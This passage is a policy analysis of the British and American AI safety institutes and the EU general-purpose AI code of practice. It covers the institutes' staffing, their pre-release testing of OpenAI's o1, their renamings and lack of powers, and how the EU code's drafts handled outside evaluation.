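### Counting years of experience

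Hogarth promised to hold himself accountable for one number, the total years of frontier AI experience in the research team. The calculation adds up each member's years:

total = years of researcher 1 + years of researcher 2 + … + years of researcher *n*

The researchers' combined experience in frontier AI started at Rajkumar's three years. It passed 50 years in September 2023 and reached 150 by the end of October, according to the taskforce's second progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). In January 2024 it was 168. Hogarth called this total the institute's "core KPI", or key performance indicator, and the taskforce had earlier suggested it as a possible measure of "state capacity in frontier AI".

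The institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024. If the 168 years were all theirs, they averaged

168 ÷ 23 ≈ 7.3 years each.

The total is high for a field whose most capable systems were only a few years old, so it must include some experience with earlier kinds of machine learning. Hogarth's reports don't define what counts. The total also rises as existing staff gain experience. If everyone stays, a team of 23 gains almost four years in two months (23 × 2 ÷ 12 ≈ 3.8), which could account for about a fifth of the increase from 150 to 168.

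The weakness more relevant to the solutionism charge is that the total counts only years spent building or studying advanced models. A recent graduate with one year at an AI company would add one year, while a product liability lawyer with 20 years of practice, a former nuclear plant inspector or a researcher who had studied how companies respond to regulators would add nothing. Anyone who judged the institute by this total would conclude that it could improve only by hiring more people with experience of advanced models.

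There was a practical reason to count this way. The taskforce said its hardest challenge had been persuading leading researchers to join, because pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned" and the big companies also offered more prestige. An organisation may reasonably track the hires it finds hardest to make. Ministries already know how to recruit lawyers, so they have less reason to announce each one.

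The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (May 2024) put the technical team at more than 30 people and no longer gave a total for years of experience. A headcount is easier to understand, but this one still excluded everyone who wasn't a technical researcher.

### People from other fields

The institute employed people with experience in central government. Ilott had led Covid strategy at the Cabinet Office early in the pandemic and had managed civil servants who worked on Brexit. He was an obvious choice if the taskforce needed someone who understood how Whitehall makes decisions.

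Before Jade Leung became the institute's chief technology officer, she worked on regulation, international governance and safety protocols at OpenAI, and wrote her doctoral thesis on the hardest problems in governing AI. Her title suggests an engineer, so sorting the leadership into "technical" and "non-technical" by title would misclassify her, or at least classify her in a way that could be disputed.

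One partner with wider interests was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops new ways to govern technology for the collective good. Two of its founders, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, joined the taskforce on secondment, and the second progress report cited the project's work on letting members of the public write the principles that guide a model. This fits the ends reading better than anything in the experience figures. But the taskforce asked them to develop social evaluations, which test how models affect people, and that work suited a testing body.

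Heidy Khlaaf led Trail of Bits' collaboration with the British taskforce. She specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems, which is close to the engineering tradition that Dobbe accuses the AI safety field of ignoring. He may be right about most of the field, but the taskforce found someone from that tradition within its first three months.

Two departures in early 2024 seem to support the critics. Chowdhury, who once led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, stepped down as research director about three months after the taskforce announced her appointment. Hogarth wrote that she and the institute would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could concentrate on other projects. In *Third Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a commentary for the trade association techUK, Buckley (2024) called her departure a "notable loss". Chowdhury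 left the part of the institute that dealt with social harm, which critics such as Alondra Nelson thought the institute neglected.

The report that announced her departure also announced that Summerfield would lead the institute's work on societal impacts. The work passed from a specialist in AI ethics to a neuroscientist who had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up. Critics could fairly call this a change of perspective, but the appointment suggests that the institute still thought social effects mattered.

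David Krueger left at the same time, and Hogarth wrote that he was returning to "academia and advocacy". Krueger is a machine learning researcher who ran a group on alignment, so by training he looks like the kind of recruit the critics had in mind. But he has argued that safety "is not purely a technical problem", so judging his views from a staff list would be misleading.

### A mixed leadership in Washington

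The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that specialises in measurement, so its first staff had colleagues who knew a lot about testing but not about frontier models. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been a special assistant to President Biden for economic policy, according to Longterm Wiki. Its chief technology officer was Elham Tabassi, a NIST scientist.

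Five more leaders joined them in April 2024. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Paul Christiano as head of AI safety and Adam Russell as chief vision officer. Mara Campbell would be chief of staff and run operations on an acting basis, Stanford political philosopher Rob Reich would be a senior adviser, and Mark Latonero would handle international engagement. Of the seven leaders, only Christiano and Tabassi held clearly technical posts, and only Christiano was prominent in the safety community.

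He was also the only one whose appointment became a public controversy. In March 2024, before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff members and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, which prioritizes humanity's long-term future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. According to the article, Raimondo chose him directly, and one source alleged that officials had rushed his hiring.

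The evidence for a revolt is thin. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge". It did not report how many people threatened to leave or establish that its sources worked at NIST. Ars Technica, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, later described the opposition as "rumors" and the original report as controversial. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment but had received no reply when it published. There is no known public denial from NIST. Raimondo went ahead with the appointments and defended the new leaders as the best in their fields.

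Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gave VentureBeat a more careful account of why scientists might worry. NIST had always done methodical, well-grounded measurement, he explained, and was now trying to build tests for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He thought the secretary should reconsider if one appointment would cost NIST some of its best scientists. But he also pointed out that Biden's executive order had asked for work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which he considered Christiano extremely qualified. (Christiano's training was in mathematics and computer science, so this must refer to testing models for such dangers more than to knowledge of the weapons.)

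If the report was accurate, the quarrel was between two groups of technical people. The NIST scientists feared that a man with strong beliefs about the future would lower their standards of measurement. They weren't asking for lawyers or public hearings. Their concern about the institution's independence is serious, but it has little to do with whether AI risk has a technical solution.

The Christiano case also shows how easily reporters can mistake a person's affiliations for his beliefs. His career is well documented and his ties to effective altruism are publicly known, but neither establishes what he thought a public institute should do or whether he would bend its results. The people who feared he would were making a prediction, and they might have been right.

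In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to NIST to criticise its lack of transparency about research grants connected with the new institute. VentureBeat, citing Politico, reported that the dispute centred on a possible grant to RAND and that NIST had not announced a competitive process. The article described RAND as tied to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism. The lawmakers were concerned with how a public body chooses its partners, and even a partner with RAND's expertise could have received an unfair advantage.

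### Departures and a vacant post

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after President Trump took office. That month the new administration was preparing large cuts to the federal workforce, and Fortune (2025) warned that they might end the institute. Most of its employees were still on probation, which makes federal workers easier to dismiss. The institute also had defenders outside the safety community. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that closing it would do nothing for American competitiveness and would undermine efforts to make AI safe and effective.

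The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. While he was still completing the formalities of joining, officials picked Chris Fall instead, according to unnamed sources cited in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Fall had worked at the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk.

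Fall resigned after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Raman still held both jobs in November 2026. By then the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Raman may have less control than his title suggests. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributed this to The Information, a technology news site, which cited a White House official. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two former officials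 who described a looser arrangement, in which the centre's staff were to report informally to a White House office.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The same experts can serve very different purposes depending on who receives their results, so their qualifications don't show which purpose they will serve.

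### The investigations of funded fellows

Philanthropists also paid for people to work in government outside the two institutes. In 2023, Politico found fellows funded by Open Philanthropy in the offices of three senators who led on AI legislation. Lazzaro relayed that a fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed a licensing regime for AI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows non-profits to pay such salaries.

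Lazzaro's description of the operation as covert fits the later evidence badly, because the Washington Examiner drew partly on profiles of fellows that the Horizon Institute had published itself, along with grant records and the staff's earlier jobs. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. A co-founder and a senior director of Horizon had both worked at a Georgetown University think tank founded by Jason Matheny, who later led RAND and at one point sat on Horizon's advisory board.

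Each of these links is real, but the conclusions that critics draw from them need further evidence.

| Documented link | What critics infer | What would be needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures paid for Horizon | Fellows promote the funders' view of AI | Instructions to fellows, or a record of their advice |
| Two Horizon leaders worked at Matheny's former think tank | Horizon serves the effective altruism movement | Evidence of how it chooses and trains fellows |
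| Two fellows worked on controls on chip exports | They pursued a goal of effective altruists | Evidence that the fellows, not their hosts, chose the subject |
| A fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill on chip exports | The fellow helped write the bill | Drafts, or an account from the office |

Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked about the bill. Horizon replied that host organisations decided what fellows worked on. A source close to the institute said that fellows held a wide range of views, and some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI or against burdensome regulation. Nine fellows worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

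Horizon's replies don't answer the complaint about money. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows shouldn't work on policies in which their funder has an interest. His objection doesn't depend on what any fellow believes, because a conflict of interest is a reason for caution even if the person behaves perfectly, and a funder can shape policy just by deciding which kinds of expert Congress gets for free. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, most Horizon fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology, the subjects most relevant to the risks that worry Open Philanthropy.

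Supporters and critics of Horizon also draw opposite conclusions from fellows staying in policy work. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. The Washington Examiner treats the job offers that fellows receive as a way for Horizon's influence to persist. Both are right that fellows who stay will have more influence, whatever they use it for.

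Funding an adviser evidently didn't give the network control of the House Science Committee, or even make the committee an ally. The committee had a funded fellow in 2023, but at the end of that year its members attacked NIST over the possible grant to RAND, an organisation with close links to the network. The committee's Democrats later opposed SB 1047.

The fellows' work is also hard to reconcile with the charge of solutionism. Export controls let a government decide who may buy advanced chips. They aren't an engineering fix, because they don't change or test the models themselves. If the investigators are right that the safety community used fellows to strengthen these controls, it was trying to increase public power. The controls could still serve a narrow view of the danger, in which the main problem is that China might catch up.

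### Did governments simply hire the skill they lacked?

A simpler explanation for the number of engineers is that governments had plenty of officials who understood law and administration, but hardly anyone who understood frontier models. The evidence for this is strong in Britain, where there was one researcher among 1,500 civil servants. The taskforce borrowed Ilott from Downing Street when it needed a director who knew how to get things done in government, and recruited from outside for skills the state didn't have.

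Most people with the relevant skills worked outside the safety community, so a shortage explains less well why so many recruits and partners came from within it. One reason is that safety groups had specialised in testing for dangerous capabilities before governments wanted such tests. Pay is probably another. The taskforce admitted that it couldn't match company salaries and would have to "compete on mission". People who already feared a catastrophe had the best reason to accept less money to help prevent one, so the institute would have attracted them even if nobody in government shared their fears.

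The community may have helped with this hiring. In the second progress report, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had encouraged their networks to join and others who had used their goodwill with company leaders to promote the taskforce's work. He didn't name them, and they may not all have been safety advocates. Still, their efforts are better evidence of what people wanted than the hiring itself, because they chose to strengthen a public body they didn't work for. This suggests they thought companies' own tests were not enough, which fits the broader-means reading but also a vehicle reading in which the state makes sure the tests are good.

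The skills shortage explains why engineers got the jobs, but it depended on an earlier decision to make testing the job. The prime minister had asked for a research team that could evaluate risks at the frontier of AI, and the government lacked the machine learning expertise to do that. If he had asked for a liability regime, the ministry would have been short of lawyers who understood neural networks.

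One could test the explanation by checking whether hiring broadened once the shortage eased. In February 2024 the institute was advertising for a head of engineering, a senior research scientist, and team leads for cybersecurity and safeguards. In May it wanted more research engineers and scientists. But the shortage hadn't ended, since the team had about 30 technical researchers and a target of 50 to 60, so the continued search for technical staff doesn't necessarily show a settled preference.

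The American case is a better comparison because the people in charge changed. The Trump administration removed the word "safety" from the institute's name and dropped a former Anthropic researcher before he could start. But it kept a body that evaluates frontier models and chose Fall to run it. A Commerce Department spokesperson told MeriTalk that he brought "scientific leadership". An administration with no obligation to the safety community had also decided that a government AI institute should test models and that a scientist should lead it.

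## What the UK and US institutes did

The British and American institutes both tested advanced models before release, but neither ever had the power to block a release. Their results mattered only if someone else, such as the developer or another part of government, acted on them.

### The British institute's founding functions

In November 2023 the UK government gave its institute the job of evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and sharing information with companies, other governments, researchers and the public. The institute would not regulate anyone or decide the rules, though ministers expected its findings to inform those rules.

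The government's case for a public institute was mainly about evidence. Companies did most of the testing, they had no common standard, and outsiders couldn't verify their results. Some tests also depend on state secrets. A company may not know which detail of a weapon's design is the dangerous one, so it can't tell whether its model's answers include that detail. These reasons for a public body hold even if companies test diligently, which fits the broader-means reading. But the institute would mostly collect evidence about models, and much less about how companies behave.

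Ministers warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's abilities or to show that its safeguards worked. They therefore suggested that the institute might also develop methods for checking whether companies complied with regulation, ways for more people to contribute to decisions about AI development, and a process for the public to report harm. All of these would have helped outsiders oversee companies, but the government listed them only as possibilities.

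### The test of OpenAI's o1

The institutes' joint test of o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December 2024, is a good example of how they worked. OpenAI gave them access voluntarily, and no law required that access or the earlier testing agreements. At the Bletchley summit, nine leading companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models before and after release, according to Hogarth. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. In August, the American institute announced research and testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, MeriTalk reported.

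The institutes tested o1's abilities in cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development. They had access for "a limited period" before the public release, according to their technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Staff first ran trial versions of the tests and read the results by hand, looking for faults that made the model seem weaker than it was. They adjusted their prompts and software, ran the full tests, fixed more faults and ran everything again. The early version of o1 had trouble using software tools, so without these corrections the testers might have underestimated its abilities.

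In the cyber tests, o1 worked as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replied with a command, which the software ran inside an isolated virtual computer before sending back the result. This continued until the model found a hidden string of text or ran out of steps. The American team gave each model 40 public challenges, with ten attempts at each and at most 100 messages per attempt. Its main measure counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, since a real attacker can often try again.

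The testers compared o1 with models that were already public: its preview version, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table combines figures from the technical report and from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a shorter overview.

| Test | Team | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber challenges for a technical non-expert | UK | 79% | 90% |
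| Cyber challenges for an apprentice | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine learning models | US | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 57% | 58% |

(The technical report's summary gives o1 46 percent on the apprentice challenges, which would make it a tie, but its results section and the overview both give 36.)

o1 did better than the older models only on the American cyber challenges, and even there the uncertainty was large. The testers calculated it as

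standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of tasks − 1)

For o1 this gives √(0.45 × 0.55) ÷ √39 ≈ 0.08, or 8 percentage points, compared with a lead of 10. But the lead is more credible than it looks from this calculation, because every model attempted the same challenges. o1 solved every challenge that any other model did, plus three cryptography problems that none of the others solved.

The US institute found that o1 performed about as well as the older models on multiple-choice questions about biology research tasks. The UK institute withheld its biology results, probably for security reasons.

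The finding that o1 was about as capable as models already on sale was only mildly reassuring. The British cyber tests left out social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving access, and included just two tasks at human-expert level. The team wrote that it did not have enough time to estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities. The institutes also tested a version without all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release, so they measured the model's abilities but learned little about how well those protections would work.

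Both institutes shared their initial findings with OpenAI before it released o1. OpenAI could have delayed the model or added protections in response, but the institutes could not make it do either. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the company's account of its own testing, mentioned the institutes' evaluations but left out the results. The institutes published the results on 18 December, 13 days after the release, and warned readers not to treat them as a sign that any model was safe or appropriate for release.

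The March version of SB 1047 would have given the US institute's findings some legal weight in California, but without such a law, its findings about o1 were only advisory.

### What the British institute published and funded

UK AISI's news list gives a rough idea of its priorities. On 23 March 2026, the list had 33 posts in the category "Organisation", the oldest from September 2023. The table below puts each post in one group based on its title and one-line summary.

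| Subject | Posts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 11 | Tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet; Inspect, the institute's open-source testing software |
| Societal resilience | 4 | Systemic safety grants; work against AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
| Governance | 3 | A conference on companies' safety frameworks; the interim international scientific report |
| Technical safety research | 2 | Alignment grants; technical solutions for misuse and loss of control |
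| The institute itself, or several subjects | 13 | Progress reports, partnerships, the research agenda |

Eleven of the 20 posts with a single clear subject are about evaluation. But this counts announcements, so a one-page post has the same weight as a year of work. It also omits posts in the site's other categories and most of the technical papers, so it understates research in particular.

One subject missing from the count is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In early 2025, UK AISI promoted new papers on how safety cases could help AI developers put their safety frameworks into practice. The method comes from industries such as nuclear power, where British operators must satisfy a regulator that can withhold permission. AI developers could use a safety case to organise their own thinking, but they had no regulator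 that could reject it and keep the model off the market.

The institute's grants leaned further towards technical research than its posts did. In February 2026 it announced 60 projects under the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. New partners had brought the fund's total to £27 million. In April 2025 the institute had awarded 20 grants for "systemic safety", which concerns the wider social systems and infrastructure that AI becomes part of. The call for applications offered up to £200,000 each, so if the institute kept to that limit, the grants cost at most

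20 × £200,000 = £4 million.

On those figures, the alignment fund was almost seven times as large as the other programme. But the partners contributed some of its money and may have cared only about alignment. The two programmes also account for only part of the institute's budget of £66 million a year.

A critic could reasonably cite this difference as evidence that the institute looked mainly for technical answers, but an institute can pay researchers to look for a solution without assuming they will find one. UK AISI also works on "control", which it describes as overseeing AI systems even when they are "somewhat misaligned". That work is technical too, but it is a precaution in case alignment research falls short, which is some evidence that the institute did not assume success.

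### A new name and no law

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

This changed its remit. In 2023 the government had wanted it to study biased outputs, discrimination, harm to privacy, and AI's effects on democracy and trust in institutions. As of November 2026, its website lists seven examples of research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. The last two keep some of the original focus on society, including how AI could change people's views or reduce their autonomy, but none of the seven covers discrimination.

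Alondra Nelson's complaint that the institute had narrowed the meaning of safety became easier to defend after its focus shifted to security. But the new focus still covered some present harms, such as AI-generated child abuse material. Ministers made the decision, so it is weak evidence of what the institute's staff or the safety community wanted. A researcher who thought discrimination important would still have had to work within the new remit.

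The institute gained no new powers when it was renamed. Labour had promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July included a more cautious version. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would make companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. As of late 2026, Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI.

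Kyle's bill would have addressed two of the main objections to the institute. It would have required companies to allow the tests they had promised to allow, and it would have reduced ministers' influence over the testers. The institute would still have needed a further power to block a release.

### The American institute after 2024

The American institute also relied on agreements and advice. In July 2024 it published draft guidance for developers on managing the risk that people will misuse their models, and it revised the draft in January 2025. The guidance covered how to anticipate and measure misuse, protect a model from theft, and decide whether it was ready for release. The guidance was voluntary, but the March version of SB 1047 might have given such documents legal force in California.

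In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reported the department's complaint that regulations had been used "under the guise of national security". The department wanted the centre to "evaluate and enhance" American innovation while keeping commercial systems secure. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

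The testing continued despite these new priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The centre had renegotiated its older agreements and completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

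In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced models and cyber threats. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that the order directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's evaluations.

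CAISI nonetheless lost its main way of informing the public. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, cited people who said officials had told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while the administration carried out the order, and to take down the announcement of its May agreements. The Associated Press reported that the assessments had not resumed by November and that Congress had been asking why since August. The same instruction in December 2024 might have kept the results for o1 from the American public.

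The centre, since renamed again, still releases some work, including guidance published by NIST on how developers should prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation. As of late 2026, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre's official role as the industry's main contact in government for testing and collaborative research.

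### Power without the testers

The US government restricted models in 2026, but the testing centre had little to do with it. The Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision on Anthropic's models to a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The centre's director was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's model could do, and his staff seem to have tested it days before it went offline, but their evaluations apparently had little influence.

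The government therefore had the power that the safety institutes lacked, and could use it without their evidence. This is a problem for the broader-means reading, which values tests partly as evidence for officials. Tests serve that purpose only if officials want the evidence or are legally required to use it.

Congress was considering ways to give the centre a firmer role. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its existing functions into law and raise its authorised funding to $20 million. A draft of the Great American AI Act went further and proposed $100 million, along with the job of licensing and overseeing the organisations that audit AI companies. Transformer reported in July 2026 that the draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy, so its interest in a stronger centre is unsurprising.)

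AI companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testing if companies build their own evaluation systems or hire evaluators. One reason to keep government testing is that a company can dismiss an evaluator it pays.

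### Depending on the companies

Government institutes that rely on voluntary access have a weaker version of the same problem. A company can't dismiss them, but it can decide which model they see and for how long, or stop inviting them. The o1 test was a mild case, because the institutes got access but not enough time to find the model's limits. An institute that hopes for another invitation also has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Nothing in the o1 report suggests that the testers softened their findings, but it would be hard for outsiders to tell if they had.

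UK AISI presents its closeness to companies as a strength. It writes that working with them gives it "privileged access" to how they develop models and lets it support their safety decisions. There is some evidence for this in Transformer's observation that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by its American counterpart. But the British institute also has more than three times the staff and a much larger budget, which may explain more of the difference than trust does.

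A law could more easily compel a company to hand over a model than make its engineers explain candidly where they expect the model to fail. That is a good argument for keeping relations friendly, but a less convincing one against a legal right of access, because a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to refuse access. Parliament could require a minimum level of access and still leave the institute free to negotiate for more.

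The British institute also has more influence than its lack of formal powers suggests. It works with other agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre, and Jade Leung advised the prime minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer. An institute like this can persuade a minister to act, but this influence depends on particular people staying in their posts. The American centre's experience in 2026 suggests that it can disappear quickly.

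### If researchers solved the technical problem

If models became perfectly reliable, the British institute would lose most of its work on alignment and control. It would still need to find out how much models could help hackers, since a developer might intend its model to be useful to anyone who pays. It could also keep studying how people use AI to manipulate others and how society might become more resilient.

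The American centre would lose even less, because officials could promote American AI and track Chinese competition whether or not models were reliable. It does well on the counterfactual test largely because the Trump administration moved it towards trade and national security. That shift hardly makes it a better safety institution, and the safety community can't take credit for it.

If researchers instead proved that no one could make advanced models reliable, the British institute could measure the danger and warn ministers, who would need a new law or a suitable existing one to act. The American centre could warn officials who have already shown that they can restrict a model, but those officials could ignore the warning and keep it secret.

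## How the EU code was drafted and what it asks for

The British and American institutes could test a model only if its developer agreed. The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models themselves, and a code of practice sets out how they can do so. Safety advocates wrote the code with lawyers, academics and a former member of the European Parliament.

### A voluntary code under a binding law

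Article 53 of the AI Act covers all general-purpose models, with some exceptions for open-source ones. It requires developers to document their models and to have a policy for complying with European copyright law. Article 55 adds four duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

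The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, notes that the Act relies heavily on technical standards from European standards bodies, and that Article 56 provides for a code to turn Articles 53 and 55 into working rules. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says the code could be used until such a standard exists.

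A company that refuses to sign has the same legal duties as one that signs, and must show compliance by other means. Even for signatories, the second and third drafts both stated that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The drafters could define a good evaluation, but they couldn't create a licence or a right to sue, because Article 55 provides for neither. They also didn't need to propose a regulator, because the Commission already had one in its AI Office. The code's contents therefore don't show that the drafters had no interest in licences or liability.

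### Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs

The AI Office invited participants through an open call in the summer of 2024. Around 1,000 stakeholders were due to discuss the first draft, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. They worked in four groups, and the AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. It selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and wanted a mix of genders and nationalities. The law firm DLA Piper's briefing *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) describes their backgrounds as computer science, AI governance and law.

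| Group | Subject | Chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, computer scientist, Alicante; Alexander Peukert, copyright lawyer, Frankfurt; Rishi Bommasani, AI researcher, Stanford; Céline Castets-Renard, law professor, Ottawa |
| 2 | Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald, AI researcher, Medical University of Vienna; Marta Ziosi, AI governance researcher, Oxford; Alexander Zacherl, designer, formerly at the British institute |
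| 3 | Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, Montreal; Daniel Privitera, head of the KIRA Center, a Berlin non-profit; Nitarshan Rajkumar, AI researcher, formerly at the British technology ministry |
| 4 | Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake, former member of the European Parliament, Stanford; Anka Reuel, AI researcher, Stanford; Markus Anderljung, Centre for the Governance of AI |

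The second, third and fourth groups wrote the chapter on safety and security. Of their nine leaders, Bengio, Privitera and Anderljung had the clearest ties to the safety community. Rajkumar and Zacherl had helped build the British institute, so the number of leaders with ties rises to five if that institute is counted as part of the community.

Anderljung's two colleagues in the governance group had different backgrounds. Schaake, who led the group, spent ten years in the European Parliament, where she worked on digital rights, and has long criticised the power of technology companies. Reuel was a lead author of the paper that warned against solutionism in technical AI governance. Bengio, the best-known safety advocate of the nine, led the technical group. Crediting the safety community with the code's rules on company boards or whistleblowers would therefore require evidence that Anderljung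 wanted them more than Schaake and Reuel did.

### From 427 submissions to a final text

The AI Office's first consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions. The chairs published three drafts, in November and December 2024 and March 2025. The first drew 354 responses and the second 336. Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that the third was due in the week of 17 February but appeared on 11 March. Participants then had 19 days to comment. The Act set a deadline of 2 May for the final code, but the Commission published it on 10 July, 69 days late.

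The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is the best record of the bargaining. After most commitments, the chairs added a note on what respondents had asked for and what the chairs had changed as a result. The notes refer to "providers" (the Act's word for developers) and "other stakeholders" without naming anyone, so a demand for compulsory outside testing might have come from a safety organisation, a consumer group or a law professor.

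The second draft also had numerical targets, called key performance indicators. One was for companies to define an unacceptable level of risk for 100 percent of the risks they identified. The chairs dropped the targets from the third draft, where they explained that companies could have met some of them without making anything safer. The number of commitments for models with systemic risk fell from 19 in the second draft to 16 in the third and 10 in the final text, though much of the reduction came from merging commitments.

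The table shows where each draft dealt with four of the disputed subjects.

| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External evaluation | Measure 16 | Commitment 16 | Commitment II.11 | Measure 3.5 and Appendix 3.5 |
| List of systemic risks | Measure 6 | Commitment 3 | Measure II.3.1 and Appendix 1 | Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1 |
| Whistleblowers | Measure 18 | Commitment 18 | Commitment II.13 | Measure 8.3 |
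| Incident reports | Measure 17 | Commitment 17 | Commitment II.12 | Commitment 9 |

### Outside evaluators

Companies objected to the first draft's rules on outside assessment before release. They argued that there were still few qualified assessors and that the assessments might be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that the rules would turn into a system of advance approval. Some respondents wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary, while others insisted on strict, compulsory testing.

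The chairs sought a compromise in the second draft. Commitment 16 required outside assessment unless a company could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the European market and had the expertise to assess the risk itself. The company could disagree with the assessors as long as it recorded the disagreement. It did not have to submit its report until it released the model, so the report was not a request for approval.

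The third draft moved back towards stricter rules. Under Commitment II.11, companies would obtain outside assessments before release unless the model could be "deemed sufficiently safe". The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online, keeps outside evaluation as the default. Appendix 3.5 exempts a model that is no riskier than another already found to be safe. It also exempts a company that searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator, but that company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

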